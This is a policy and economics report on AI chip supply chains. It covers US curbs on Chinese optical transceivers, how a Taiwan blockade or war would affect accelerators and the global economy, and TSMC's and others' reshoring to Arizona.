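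### Washington's restrictions on Chinese modules

The Pentagon added Innolight to its list of Chinese military companies this year. The listing restricts little beyond the Pentagon's own purchasing, so Microsoft and Google can keep buying from Innolight.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American communications, has more power over private buyers. Its authority covers any device that emits radio waves, even unintentionally, as fast electronics do. Such a device generally needs FCC authorisation before anyone can import or sell it. The FCC can't authorise anything on its Covered List of equipment that the government considers an unacceptable security risk.

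On 22 July 2026 the FCC extended this ban to parts. Its *Third Report and Order and Third Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) bars authorisation of any device with a "logic-bearing" component from a listed company if that company could not have got the whole device authorised. The FCC exempted only "dumb" components such as screws and nails. The rule took effect on 13 October, and within weeks the FCC had barred two products containing chips from HiSilicon, a Huawei subsidiary, according to Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

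A transceiver has a processor and a controller, so it counts as logic-bearing. But the rule applies only to parts from listed companies, and neither Innolight nor Eoptolink is on the FCC's list. The law firm Pillsbury notes that the FCC has asked for comments on banning every component from listed companies. That wouldn't affect Innolight or Eoptolink either unless the FCC listed them.

In August, Reuters reported that the FCC was drafting a separate ban on new models of Chinese transceivers, which officials wanted in force by the end of the year. Innolight replied that the FCC had issued no such document, according to TechNode's *Chinese optical-module makers respond to reported US restrictions on imports* (2026).

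The effect would depend on details that the FCC hasn't published:

- **Company or country.** Innolight and Eoptolink have large factories in Thailand, which do much of the final assembly for American customers. A ban based on where a module is made could miss these, while one based on ownership would not.
- **Foreign or Chinese.** When the FCC listed drones, routers, power inverters and robots over the past year, it covered everything made abroad or without mostly American content. The same wording would catch modules that Coherent and Lumentum assemble in their own Asian factories.
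- **What counts as new.** Cignal AI (2026), a research firm that follows the optical market, points out that revised or cheaper versions of 800G and 1.6T modules could count as new models. Because 1.6T is at an early stage, with many revisions to come, even a ban on new models could soon affect much of what data centres buy.

Companies could apply for exemptions. For the existing categories, the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security can approve a foreign product if its maker presents a plan to move production to the United States. By late November, 71 companies had obtained approvals and the average review time had fallen from 40 days to 24, according to the law firm Steptoe's *FCC Moves Full Speed Ahead On Covered List* (2026). Coherent could probably get an exemption, but Innolight would have a harder time because the Pentagon has just put it on its own list.

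### Could a transceiver be used against a data centre?

Officials fear that Beijing could use Chinese transceivers to steal data, install malware or disrupt service. Republican leaders of the House China committee argue that a company on the Pentagon's list "should not be wiring America's data centres".

Quinn considers disruption the only plausible threat. A transceiver turns bits into light without interpreting them, and cloud companies encrypt much of their traffic before it reaches the transceiver. The transceiver also has no outside connection of its own for sending stolen data. To install malware, it would have to exploit an existing fault in the switch's software, and nobody has documented a transceiver doing that.

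Encryption may be a weaker defence than this suggests. Microsoft's assurance, which Quinn quotes, covers traffic within and between its regions, but some companies may not encrypt the links between accelerators during training, where encryption can slow the work. Even if those links are unencrypted, a spy would still need a way to get the data out of the building.

Sabotage is harder to dismiss. Researchers showed in a 2013 simulation that a chipmaker could add a malicious circuit that is very difficult to detect, and a later team built one into a working chip. Such a circuit in a module's controller might shut the module down after a rare event, such as a sudden change in temperature. A cluster that lost thousands of links at once would stop working until technicians replaced the modules. No one has publicly confirmed an implant of this kind in commercial computing hardware.

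A ban on new models of Chinese modules would do little to reduce that danger soon, because millions of existing modules would stay in place. It makes more sense as a way to limit future dependence. The US government found it slow and expensive to remove Huawei's equipment from American telephone networks, and officials reportedly want to avoid repeating that with optics. China could also interrupt the supply of modules without tampering with any of them.

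### The industry's objections

Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Meta, CoreWeave and Cisco have lobbied against the ban. They told White House officials that American companies might need up to ten years to comply, according to AsiaOne's *Trump's China data centre curb advances despite Amazon, Google, Meta lobbying* (2026). They also warned that China could retaliate by banning exports of indium phosphide (InP), which would stop American optics companies from replacing the Chinese modules.

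A technology trade group says a ban could bring data-centre construction almost to a halt. Many cloud companies have already bought their accelerators, and John Miller, the group's general counsel, said that without transceivers those chips "literally could just sit there". The argument is serious because a missing module can leave an accelerator idle, even though the module costs a small fraction of what the accelerator does.

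The ten-year estimate is probably too pessimistic, and it comes from companies that benefit from cheap Chinese modules. A new plant for InP wafers takes two or three years, and an assembly line should not take much longer. Buyers would also have to test and approve each new product. But a ban that affected most modules in 2027 would cause a severe shortage, because Coherent and Lumentum already can't meet demand.

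The FCC is considering a compromise that would ban only modules capable of 3.2 terabits a second, twice the speed of the newest ones now on sale. Manufacturers won't produce these in volume until 2028, and widespread installation should follow in 2029. American companies would have time to expand, and Innolight, which is well placed to lead at that speed, would lose its next generation of sales in the United States. But if officials believed Chinese modules were an urgent sabotage risk, it would be odd to let data centres keep installing them for two more years.

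In mid-November the administration was pressing ahead with the plan, but people familiar with it said it could still be shelved. As of 25 November, the Covered List still did not include transceivers as a category. Congress is considering a narrower bill, introduced in September, that would keep Chinese transceivers out of sensitive federal systems.

### More lasers and more wafers

In March 2026 Nvidia announced investments of $2 billion each in the American suppliers Coherent and Lumentum. The investments help Nvidia secure a share of their output, but that output will take time to grow. Lumentum is sold out through 2028, even though it is quadrupling production.

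Coherent is doubling its indium phosphide (InP) capacity in Texas this year and plans to more than double it again by the end of 2027. The US Commerce Department has agreed to provide up to $50 million to expand an InP chip plant in the state. But these plants make lasers from blank wafers, so doubling their output requires about twice as many wafers unless they get more lasers from each one.

Much of the additional wafer supply will come from China. AXT raised about $632 million from shareholders in April to expand Tongmei and develop larger wafers. It doubled its InP capacity by August and plans to double it again in 2027. Lumentum, which has mainly bought from Sumitomo and JX, signed a supply agreement with AXT in July that runs through 2031, and paid $43.5 million in advance. Coherent has signed a three-year agreement, according to International Business Times' *AXT Stock Rockets 15%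 as AI Chip Rally Returns*. The American laser makers will get more wafers, but Beijing will be able to delay more of their supply. Lumentum presumably had little choice, since Sumitomo uses much of its own output and capacity elsewhere is growing slowly.

### Silicon photonics and co-packaged optics

New designs can reduce the amount of InP in each link. In silicon photonics, a foundry builds the modulators, detectors and light-guiding channels on a silicon chip. The laser remains a separate InP part, but it only has to shine steadily, and several lanes can share it. A module with eight lanes might need two lasers instead of eight. Shared lasers have to be more powerful, so InP use falls by less than the number of lasers does.

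Silicon photonics won't necessarily favour the United States. The chips don't require EUV lithography, which China lacks, and a pilot line in Wuxi, China, began mass-producing six-inch photonic wafers in 2025.

Co-packaged optics would change the supply chain more. In an ordinary switch, the electrical signal loses much of its strength on the way from the chip to the module at the front, so the module needs a signal processor that uses a lot of power. Co-packaged optics moves the optical parts onto the same substrate as the switch chip, so the electrical signal travels only a short distance. Fewer, more powerful lasers sit in a separate plug-in unit, where technicians can replace them. A related design, near-packaged optics, puts the optical parts on the circuit board a few centimetres from the chip.

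Optics built into the switch package are harder to repair than ordinary transceivers. A technician can replace a failed transceiver within minutes, but a failed optical part inside the package may mean replacing a much more expensive piece of equipment. Customers can also buy ordinary transceivers from several suppliers and mix them, which is harder once the optics are part of the switch.

Co-packaging would take work away from companies like Innolight, because attaching optical parts to a switch chip is a form of advanced packaging. TSMC, Intel, Samsung and GlobalFoundries are developing the technology. Nvidia's first co-packaged switches use a TSMC process that stacks an electronic die on a photonic one. Data centres that adopted them would need fewer Chinese modules but would depend even more on TSMC's packaging. The lasers would still need indium phosphide, and Chinese companies would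 keep some of the business, since Nvidia's partners for these switches include TFC, a Chinese maker of optical components.

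## What a disruption of Taiwan's chip supply would do

TSMC makes and packages nearly all Western AI accelerators in Taiwan, so a disruption there would affect every major AI company. An earthquake might stop some factories for a few days. A Chinese blockade could stop chip exports without damaging the factories, and a war could destroy the factories themselves.

### What would stop, and how soon

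Taiwan's chipmakers are used to earthquakes. In April 2024 the island had its strongest in 25 years, and TSMC had more than 70% of its equipment running again within ten hours. A weaker one in January 2025 struck closer to TSMC's factories in Tainan and cost the company about NT$5.3 billion ($160 million), partly because it had to scrap wafers. Shipments of fuel, chemicals and finished chips continued after both earthquakes.

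If a disruption ruined wafers at TSMC, AI companies might not see a gap in Nvidia's deliveries for up to four months, because TSMC makes a logic die about 16 weeks before the finished accelerator ships. Damage to a packaging plant would affect deliveries in about half that time. A long power failure would have similar effects but could stop many factories at once.

In a customs quarantine, China would claim the right to inspect traffic to Taiwan without declaring a blockade. Analysts disagree about how much trade would stop. In a scenario by the China scholar Eyck Freymann, quoted by the newsletter Doomberg, China's first steps "do not automatically rupture any supply chains". But insurers might then make it impossible for ships to sail, according to Origo's *Elég egy szikra* (2026), a Hungarian summary of a Time article.

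Accelerators are light and valuable, so they usually leave Taiwan by air, while the island's gas arrives by tanker. Nvidia might therefore keep receiving chips for a while even as Taiwan's power stations ran short of fuel. Bloomberg Economics expects China would probably also require planes bound for Taiwan to declare their cargo or land in China first. If China made departing planes land there too, they would bring Nvidia's best chips into a country to which US rules bar their export.

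A full blockade would stop Taiwan from exporting finished chips and from importing fuel, Japanese chemicals and Korean memory. It would also keep out the foreign engineers who service its chipmaking machines. Bloomberg Economics expects chip stocks elsewhere to run out within weeks. Server factories in Texas and Mexico would then have no accelerators to install, and SK Hynix would have few places to send its high-bandwidth memory. If Taiwan's chip factories had stood idle, exports could take months to restart after the blockade ended.

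War would add physical damage. Many of Taiwan's military targets are close to its industrial centres, cyberattacks could cut off power and water, and engineers might refuse to work under fire. Fighting would probably also disrupt Japanese and South Korean ports, which would interrupt the supply of memory and packaging materials. Rebuilding would be very slow. If Taiwan lost 150 EUV machines (an illustrative number), ASML would need more than two years to replace them at its recent rate of 17 a quarter, even if it sold none to anyone else.

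### How Bloomberg Economics gets to $10.6 trillion

Bloomberg Economics estimates that a US–China war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10.6 trillion in its first year. These are its estimates of lost GDP:

| | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 12.5% | 40% (assumed) |
| China | 8.9% | 11% |
| United States | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| World | 5.3% | 9.6% |

Bloomberg Economics estimates from 2024 factory capacity that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips and 31% of less advanced ones. It assumes that a manufacturer's output falls in line with its chip supply, because a car with one chip missing can't be sold. In its blockade scenario, production of advanced electronics such as smartphones falls 60%, and production of cars and home electronics falls 30%.

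In the war scenario, China also stops exporting its own older chips, and materials become scarce everywhere. Production outside China falls 75% for advanced electronics and 65% for other goods that contain chips, but only 30% inside China.

Bloomberg Economics also models the damage from lost trade and financial panic. It assumes that a war would stop all trade between the United States and China, that their allies would impose tariffs, and that the panic would be about as severe as the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. To avoid counting the same loss twice, it uses only the larger of the chip shock and the trade shock for each industry.

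The industries that use chips directly produce almost $6 trillion of value a year. Even if they all lost 75% of their output, the loss would be about $4.5 trillion, so more than half of the $10.6 trillion must come from effects on other industries, trade and finance. That total is an estimate of the cost of a war between the world's two largest economies, which includes more than the loss of chips.

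Several assumptions could be far off. For simplicity, Bloomberg Economics assumes that both the war and the blockade last a year, though it thinks a war could plausibly last only a few months and a blockade would end much sooner. It also assumes that the fighting stays in Asia and nobody uses nuclear weapons. Manufacturers might find substitutes or draw on stocks of chips, which would reduce the damage. But if all production that depends on chips stopped, the loss would exceed 15% of world GDP.

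Other estimates vary widely. A confidential 2022 study for the American chip industry estimated that a cut-off would reduce US output by 11% and China's by 16%, according to Newsmax's *Bessent Warns of 'Economic Apocalypse' if Taiwan Lost* (2026). The US figure is more than three times Bloomberg Economics' estimate for a blockade, and the industry was then asking Congress for factory subsidies. Rhodium Group estimated that a blockade would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk before sanctions or escalation, as reported in The Western Journal's *A China-Taiwan War Could Bring The Global Economy to Its Knees*. That figure measures activity at risk rather than lost GDP, so it doesn't contradict Bloomberg Economics' estimate.

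### Why China's economy is more exposed

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. It modeled a Taiwan shock and a decoupling using input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other.

Such tables reveal chips that a company buys indirectly. Suppose a carmaker spends 1% of a car's value on chips and 20% on electronic modules, and chips make up 10% of the modules' value. The full chip content of the car is then

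1% + (20% × 10%) = 3%

or three times what the carmaker's own purchases suggest. Module makers have suppliers too, so economists repeat the step through the whole chain. They can then estimate how much each industry would lose in a shortage and add up the losses for a country. Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos (2023), in *Hidden Exposure*, used input-output data to show that American reliance on foreign suppliers, especially Chinese ones, is much greater than ordinary trade statistics suggest.

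China's higher exposure probably comes largely from its factories. Manufacturing makes up about a quarter of China's GDP and a tenth of America's, so China's exposure would be 2.5 times America's if factories in both countries depended equally on foreign chips. Bloomberg Economics' blockade estimates put the ratio at 2.8. The ratio drops to 1.7 in its war scenario, mainly because China keeps its older chips for its own factories.

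The ratio is a poor guide to whose AI industry would suffer more. Input-output tables cover what an industry uses up in a year, such as parts and electricity. Accelerators last for several years, so statisticians count them as investment. A model based on the tables can include a server maker's lost production, but it will largely miss the harm to an AI company that can't double its computing power as planned.

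### RAND's exercise

*Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023), from the research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which US government officials, congressional representatives and people from industries that rely on chips responded to two scenarios. In one, China took over Taiwan peacefully, and in the other, Taiwan resisted.

They generally found no good short-term options in either case. Supporting Taiwanese resistance risked long economic turbulence that American voters might not tolerate. Peaceful unification would presumably leave the factories running, but Beijing would control who got the chips.

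Most players had not known how long other factories would take to build or how much they would cost. Better preparation might have improved their decisions, but it would not have created spare manufacturing capacity. Martin and colleagues concluded that Taiwan's dominance gave China a potential advantage, which seems to conflict with Epoch AI's finding. Both can be true because a country with a more exposed economy may still hold out longer if its government cares more about the outcome. China would also have something to gain from unification, whereas everyone loses supply in Epoch AI's Taiwan shock.

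### Installed chips would keep working

A cut-off would stop AI companies from growing long before it reduced what they already had. Suppose a company has a million accelerators and plans to have two million a year later. If deliveries stop and 5% of its chips fail, it ends the year with 950,000, which is less than half of what it planned but nearly all of what it started with. ChatGPT would keep running, but new users and new models would have to share the existing chips.

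The financial damage could come much faster. Nvidia's revenue depends almost entirely on chips from TSMC, and AI companies borrow and sign data-centre contracts expecting to keep growing. The Straits Times' *The chips chokehold that could end the AI investment boom* predicts that a serious disruption would halt the boom. Bloomberg Economics acknowledges that the financial shock could be larger than in its model, since TSMC's ten largest customers alone have a combined market value of $14 trillion.

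Stockpiles would help only a little. Origo points out that chips have no equivalent of emergency oil reserves and quickly become outdated. AI companies also have few to stockpile while they are short of chips.

China wouldn't necessarily gain ground. Huawei would become one of the largest makers of new accelerators, but it will produce the equivalent of only about 880,000 Nvidia H100s in 2026. In October, China had the equivalent of an estimated 4.6 million H100s, including about 1 million rented abroad. If a war cut off the rented chips and Huawei kept producing at this year's rate, China would have about 4.5 million a year later. Huawei would probably struggle to maintain that rate, because it still relies on foreign memory and machine parts. A cut-off lasting several years would favour China more, because its factories would keep making chips while American companies waited for new plants.

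### The Hormuz crisis

Chipmakers faced a milder supply disruption in 2026. War broke out in late February between Iran and the United States and Israel, and most ships soon stopped using the Strait of Hormuz, the Persian Gulf's only outlet to the sea. This blocked about a fifth of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas (LNG) and roughly a third of its helium, which chipmakers use to cool wafers. It also threatened supplies of sulphur and bromine, according to Semafor's *Iran war exposes risks to the AI boom* (2026).

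Taiwan looked very vulnerable to a disruption in LNG supply. According to the World Economic Forum (2026), it closed its last nuclear reactor in 2025, gets around half of its electricity from LNG, and has less than two weeks of LNG in strategic reserve. Epoch AI puts gas's share of electricity at 30 to 40%. In March the strategist Marko Papic predicted that chip production would be severely disrupted if the Strait of Hormuz stayed closed for another month, according to Female Invest's *How the Iran war could derail the AI boom*.

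Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) was more optimistic, because chipmakers can afford to pay far more for energy than other companies. TSMC used 25 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024, at about 11 cents each:

25 billion × $0.11 ≈ $2.8 billion

That was about 3% of its revenue. Gas prices in Asia had risen about 70%, but Epoch AI estimated that electricity would have to become more than ten times as expensive to threaten chip factories. Taiwan's government also said a major LNG producer had promised to meet its needs.

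Helium was harder to judge. A Moody's analyst told Fortune (2026) that it has "no viable substitute at scale". But semiconductors account for only about a quarter of the world's helium use, so chipmakers could outbid other buyers. They could also draw on stored and recycled helium and long-term contracts, according to Moody's in Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026). South Korea expected its reserves to last through June.

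The strait was still closed in late April, yet TSMC's most advanced lines ran at full capacity in the second quarter, and global foundry revenue grew 13% in the third. Papic's forecast was wrong about chips, at least the most advanced ones. Rich chipmakers seem able to cope with a material becoming scarce and expensive, as long as they can still buy it.

In a blockade, TSMC couldn't get gas by paying more for it, because no tankers would get through. Taiwan could keep its chip factories running for some time by rationing electricity to everyone else. TSMC uses around a tenth of the island's electricity, and about half of the total comes from gas, so if all gas-fired generation stopped, TSMC would need around a fifth of what was left. But its suppliers need power too, and the blockade would keep the finished chips in Taiwan.

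### Does the chip industry protect Taiwan?

Many Taiwanese believe that their chip industry acts as a "silicon shield" that discourages China from attacking, because an attack would badly damage China's own economy and give the United States a strong reason to defend the island. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that Washington should use its dependence on Taiwan's chips to make a business case for stability, at home and in Beijing.

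Capturing the factories wouldn't help China much either, because they need foreign parts, materials and engineers, and ASML could stop servicing its machines. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) raises the possibility that a Dutch lithography machine, rather than aircraft carriers or nuclear weapons, could deter the next war over Taiwan.

Sceptics reply that governments sometimes accept enormous economic losses for territory, as Russia did in Ukraine. Bloomberg Economics thinks China might attack despite the risks if it believed Taiwan was about to separate permanently. US intelligence agencies say China has no current plan to invade in 2027, but this is weak evidence that the silicon shield works, because Beijing also has reason to fear losing a war. The shield is probably weaker against a quarantine than an invasion, because China could tighten or relax a quarantine depending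 on the damage to its own factories.

According to an article in Lawfare, US export controls weaken the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry. If China can't buy Taiwan's best AI chips, it has less to lose when TSMC stops making them. It might even welcome a disruption that hurt American AI companies more than its own. Domino Theory describes a feedback loop in which China races to end its dependence on foreign computing power while the United States becomes more reliant on Taiwan.

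The export controls cover only a small part of the chip supply China would lose. Xiaomi and Oppo still need phone chips from TSMC, and Chinese factories put Taiwanese chips into cars, computers and machinery. That trade accounts for much of the damage in Bloomberg Economics' blockade scenario, in which China's loss as a share of GDP is nearly three times that of the United States.

The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* argues instead that huge American investments in AI tie US interests more closely to Taiwan and could reinforce its "silicon shield." That would help deter Beijing only if it believes the United States would fight for its chip supply. President Trump has questioned the logic of defending Taiwan, and players in RAND's game found that supporting Taiwanese resistance could be politically unsustainable.

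A disruption would still hurt China, even in AI. Rented and smuggled chips provide more than two fifths of its computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, and TSMC makes nearly all of them. If the November 2026 rule on renting works, it will slow Chinese AI but also reduce China's dependence on TSMC, which may weaken this part of the deterrent.

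## Moving production to the United States and Europe

A second source of AI chips outside Taiwan would soften the effects of a blockade or war around the island. The Biden administration tried to create one with subsidies, and the Trump administration has relied more on tariffs and trade deals. TSMC now makes 4-nanometre chips in Arizona and plans 12 plants there, but it can't yet package accelerators at the site. Its only European factory will make chips for cars and industrial equipment.

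### Grants and tax credits

A chipmaker choosing between Taiwan and Arizona compares each factory's cost with its potential earnings, and US subsidies lower the cost of building in Arizona. The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion of its $52 billion for factories, and the Commerce Department pays each grant in stages as the company meets its targets. The largest awards, all finalised in late 2024, were up to $7.9 billion for Intel, $6.6 billion for TSMC, $6.2 billion for Micron and $4.7 billion for Samsung. TSMC can also borrow up to $5 billion from the government, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday*.

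The tax credit is worth more than the grants. It originally refunded 25% of what a company spent on a chip factory's buildings and equipment, and in July 2025 Congress raised this to 35% for facilities that start operating in 2026 or later. At 35%, the credit on a $20 billion factory is $7 billion, more than TSMC's whole grant. To qualify, companies must begin construction by the end of 2026, which may have influenced TSMC's decision to start building its fifth Arizona factory on 4 December.

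TSMC's grant was about 10% of the $65 billion it planned to invest in Arizona at the time, but only 2.5% of the $265 billion it now plans to invest there. TSMC attributes the increase to demand from American customers. The US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credits a trade deal with Taiwan for the latest $100 billion. TSMC is building so much because of demand, and so much of it is in Arizona probably in part because of political pressure.

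### The government's stake in Intel

In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion of Intel's unpaid grants into shares, using $5.7 billion from the CHIPS Act and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. The government received 433 million shares at $20.47 each, just under 10% of the company, but no seat on the board. It can buy another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business. This option makes selling the factories less attractive to other shareholders.

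Intel got the money sooner and with fewer conditions, but Washington had already promised it most of it. Intel's foundry business lacks outside customers. At TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), C.C. Wei said that choosing a chip technology is "not buying milk from 7-Eleven" and that bringing a new one into volume production takes about five years. Wei has an obvious interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but they would have to redesign their chips for Intel's process.

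The stake also creates a conflict of interest. The government now owns part of a competitor of TSMC and Samsung while asking both to build in the United States and deciding who gets tariff exemptions.

### Tariffs on imported chips

A tariff makes imported chips more expensive, which makes a factory in the United States more attractive. In August 2025, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on chips but promised to exempt companies that committed to building in the country, according to *Trump enacts 25% tariff on chips* (Buchwald and Eadicicco, 2026).

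The tariff he imposed in January 2026 is much narrower. It is 25%, and Mondaq's *Presidential Action On Semiconductors And Critical Minerals Under Section 232* (2026) lists two technical ranges that it covers:

| TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip in this range |
|---|---|---|
| 14,000–17,500 | 4,500–5,000 | Nvidia H200 |
| 20,800–21,100 | 5,800–6,200 | AMD MI325X |

Washington wanted a 25% share of sales of these chips to China. Nvidia's Blackwell B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, is outside both ranges. The tariff would therefore not apply to most accelerators bound for new American data centres, even without an exemption.

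AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power are exempt from the 25% tariff. The Commerce Department was due to report on the data-centre chip market by 1 July, which could decide whether the exemption survives. It had not published the report by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). The Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon and Google, estimates that charging data centres the tariff would cost the economy $90 billion a year and eliminate 243,000 jobs. That estimate must assume a much broader tariff than the present one, since American data centres don't buy nearly enough H200s and MI325Xs to produce such losses.

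A broader tariff may still come. One option is to extend chip tariffs to laptops, consoles and servers (Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*). In September, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said a broad chip tariff was coming, with exemptions for companies that commit to American production (Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*). But when the administration proposed separate tariffs on 14 economies in November, it left out chips, servers and most chipmaking machines, except for some extra duties on Chinese technology (Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*). A final decision on the proposed tariffs is due by 11 March.

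The administration has good reasons to hesitate. Tariffs on servers and chipmaking machines would raise the cost of the data centres and factories it wants companies to build. A broad tariff could also penalise American production. If TSMC makes a die in Arizona and packages it in Taiwan, the finished chip comes back as an import and would be subject to the tariff unless the rules made an exception.

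Threatening a tariff avoids these costs and may still influence a company planning a factory that will run for decades. But the threat becomes less convincing each time the government misses its own deadline.

### The US–Taiwan deal

The United States and Taiwan announced their deal the day after Trump imposed the chip tariff. Taiwanese companies are to invest $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan's government is to provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees, according to Foley Hoag's *Trump Administration Adopts A Dual-Track Approach To Restore U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership* (2026). The US Department of Commerce now describes the guarantees as "additional Taiwan investment", which is misleading because a guarantee covers a lender's losses if a borrower defaults, and companies may not borrow the full amount. TSMC's $265 billion can't simply be added to these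 figures, because part of it presumably counts towards the first $250 billion.

Companies that build in the United States get better treatment under national-security tariffs on chips. Under terms announced in January, a Taiwanese company can import 2.5 times its planned American capacity duty-free while it builds, and 1.5 times its new capacity once the factory is finished. If TSMC were building a plant for 20,000 wafers a month, it could import the equivalent of 50,000 a month duty-free during construction and 30,000 afterwards. To keep the larger allowance, it would have to start another plant.

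This incentive is clever but worth little while the tariff covers so few chips. Part of the wider bargain has also changed, because the Supreme Court struck down Trump's general tariffs in February and Taiwan is among the economies facing the replacements proposed in November (News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026)). Taiwan has therefore promised a great deal of investment in return for protection from tariffs that are mostly not yet in force.

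### What TSMC has built in Arizona

TSMC has one factory producing chips in Arizona and is installing machines in a second. In this table, A16 and A14 are TSMC's names for its 1.6- and 1.4-nanometre-class processes.

| Plant | Process | State in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory 1 | 4 nm | producing | since late 2024 |
| Factory 2 | 3 nm | installing equipment | third quarter of 2027 |
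| Factory 3 | 2 nm and A16 | under construction | 2028 at the earliest |
| Factory 4 | 2 nm or newer | early construction | no date |
| Factory 5 | 2 nm or newer | ground broken 4 December | no date |
| TSMC packaging plant | CoWoS and 3D stacking | early construction | by 2029 |
| Amkor packaging plant | advanced packaging and testing | under construction | 2028 |

People News' *川普盛讚魏哲家「大人物」 台積電2650億美元布局曝最新進度* gives the process for the third factory, and UDN gives its earliest date. Machines should start arriving there in September 2027, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). The campus's roadmap also includes the A14 process, but GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) notes that the newest factory has no public production date.

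TSMC's second Arizona factory is about a year behind the company's December 2022 plan to make 3-nanometre chips there in 2026 (TSMC, 2022). The third factory is ahead of its previous target. TSMC had started initial work on the packaging plant by April 2026, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026).

TSMC doesn't publish the output of its Arizona factories, but in 2022 it planned for the first two to make more than 600,000 wafers a year. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used about 400,000 advanced wafers for all their accelerators in 2025. At the planned output, the two factories could have supplied all four companies that year if Apple and other customers had given up their share and someone had been able to package the dies.

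The later factories are much less certain. TSMC says the schedule for its latest $100 billion investment depends on the market and customers. Once all the announced plants are built, about 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below will be in Arizona, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. TSMC gave the same percentage in 2025, before it added four more plants, so either the figure is out of date or TSMC expects its capacity in Taiwan to grow just as fast. TSMC has 13 plants in development in Taiwan and five or six abroad, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026).

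TSMC is also considering a $22.6 billion factory in Brazos County, Texas, and has told officials that a property tax break would be a deciding factor, Hindustan Times reports. The company has held talks with Elon Musk about Terafab, a chip complex planned in the same state. TSMC insists on operating any factory it takes part in, while Musk wants Terafab to run its own factories. Musk hopes to produce a test chip in mid-2027 and begin volume production in the second half of 2028, which would be extraordinarily fast for a newcomer.

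### Other American plants

Intel has been making its 2-nanometre-class chips in Chandler, Arizona, since 2025. Its larger project in Ohio was supposed to open in 2025 but has slipped to 2030 or 2031. Samsung's factory in Taylor, Texas, was due in 2024, but Samsung slowed the work because it lacked customers and moved the opening to 2026. In July 2025 Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract for chips from the plant. Subsidies did not prevent the delays in Ohio and Texas because neither company wanted to equip a factory without enough orders to fill it.

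The memory maker Micron expects its first new factory in Idaho to begin producing DRAM in 2027, and one in New York around 2030. SK Hynix is building a plant in Indiana that will stack and package high-bandwidth memory from 2028, using DRAM dies still made in South Korea.

Server assembly is moving fastest, with Foxconn in Houston and Wistron in Fort Worth. Nvidia said in April 2025 that it aimed to produce up to $500 billion of AI equipment in the United States over four years. A server can count towards that total even if its chips and memory, which make up most of its value, come from Asia.

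### An accelerator that starts in Arizona

Suppose TSMC makes the logic dies for an Nvidia accelerator in Phoenix. These are the remaining steps, and where they could happen in 2029 if the companies keep to their plans:

| Step | 2026 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | Arizona | Arizona |
| DRAM dies for HBM | South Korea, Taiwan, Japan | mostly the same, possibly some from Idaho |
| Stacking the HBM | mostly South Korea and Taiwan | partly Indiana |
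| Interposer | Taiwan | partly New York or Arizona |
| Joining dies and memory | Taiwan | partly Arizona |
| Substrate, film and glass cloth | Japan and Taiwan | Japan and Taiwan |
| Testing the package | Taiwan | partly Arizona |
| Boards and racks | Taiwan, Mexico, Texas and elsewhere | more in Texas |

In 2026, Nvidia's Arizona-made dies go to Taiwan to be packaged with memory made in Asia, and many of the finished accelerators then return across the Pacific. The Arizona factory therefore gives Nvidia almost no protection against a blockade of Taiwan, because nobody in Phoenix could package the dies.

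By 2029, a die made in Arizona could become a finished accelerator without passing through Taiwan. It would still need Korean memory and a substrate made with Japanese materials. Interposers from GlobalFoundries in New York will help only some chip designs, not including Blackwell.

Intel could speed up the move, because it already does advanced packaging in New Mexico. But Nvidia would have to adapt its package to Intel's technology and retest it, and every package needs memory from a supplier that has probably already sold its output.

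### Cost, workers and suppliers

AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona factory cost between 5% and 20% more than chips from Taiwan. For an accelerator, this premium is trivial relative to the selling price. If a wafer costs $20,000 in Taiwan (an illustrative price), a 20% premium adds $4,000, or $100 for each of 40 working dies. An accelerator with two dies would therefore cost $200 more to make, and it might sell for $40,000.

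The extra cost matters more to TSMC. It expects its overseas factories to reduce its gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and by three to four later. Three percentage points of its third-quarter 2026 revenue of $46.7 billion is $1.4 billion, or $5.6 billion over a year at that rate. TSMC can afford this because its gross margin is 66%, but a less profitable foundry would struggle to.

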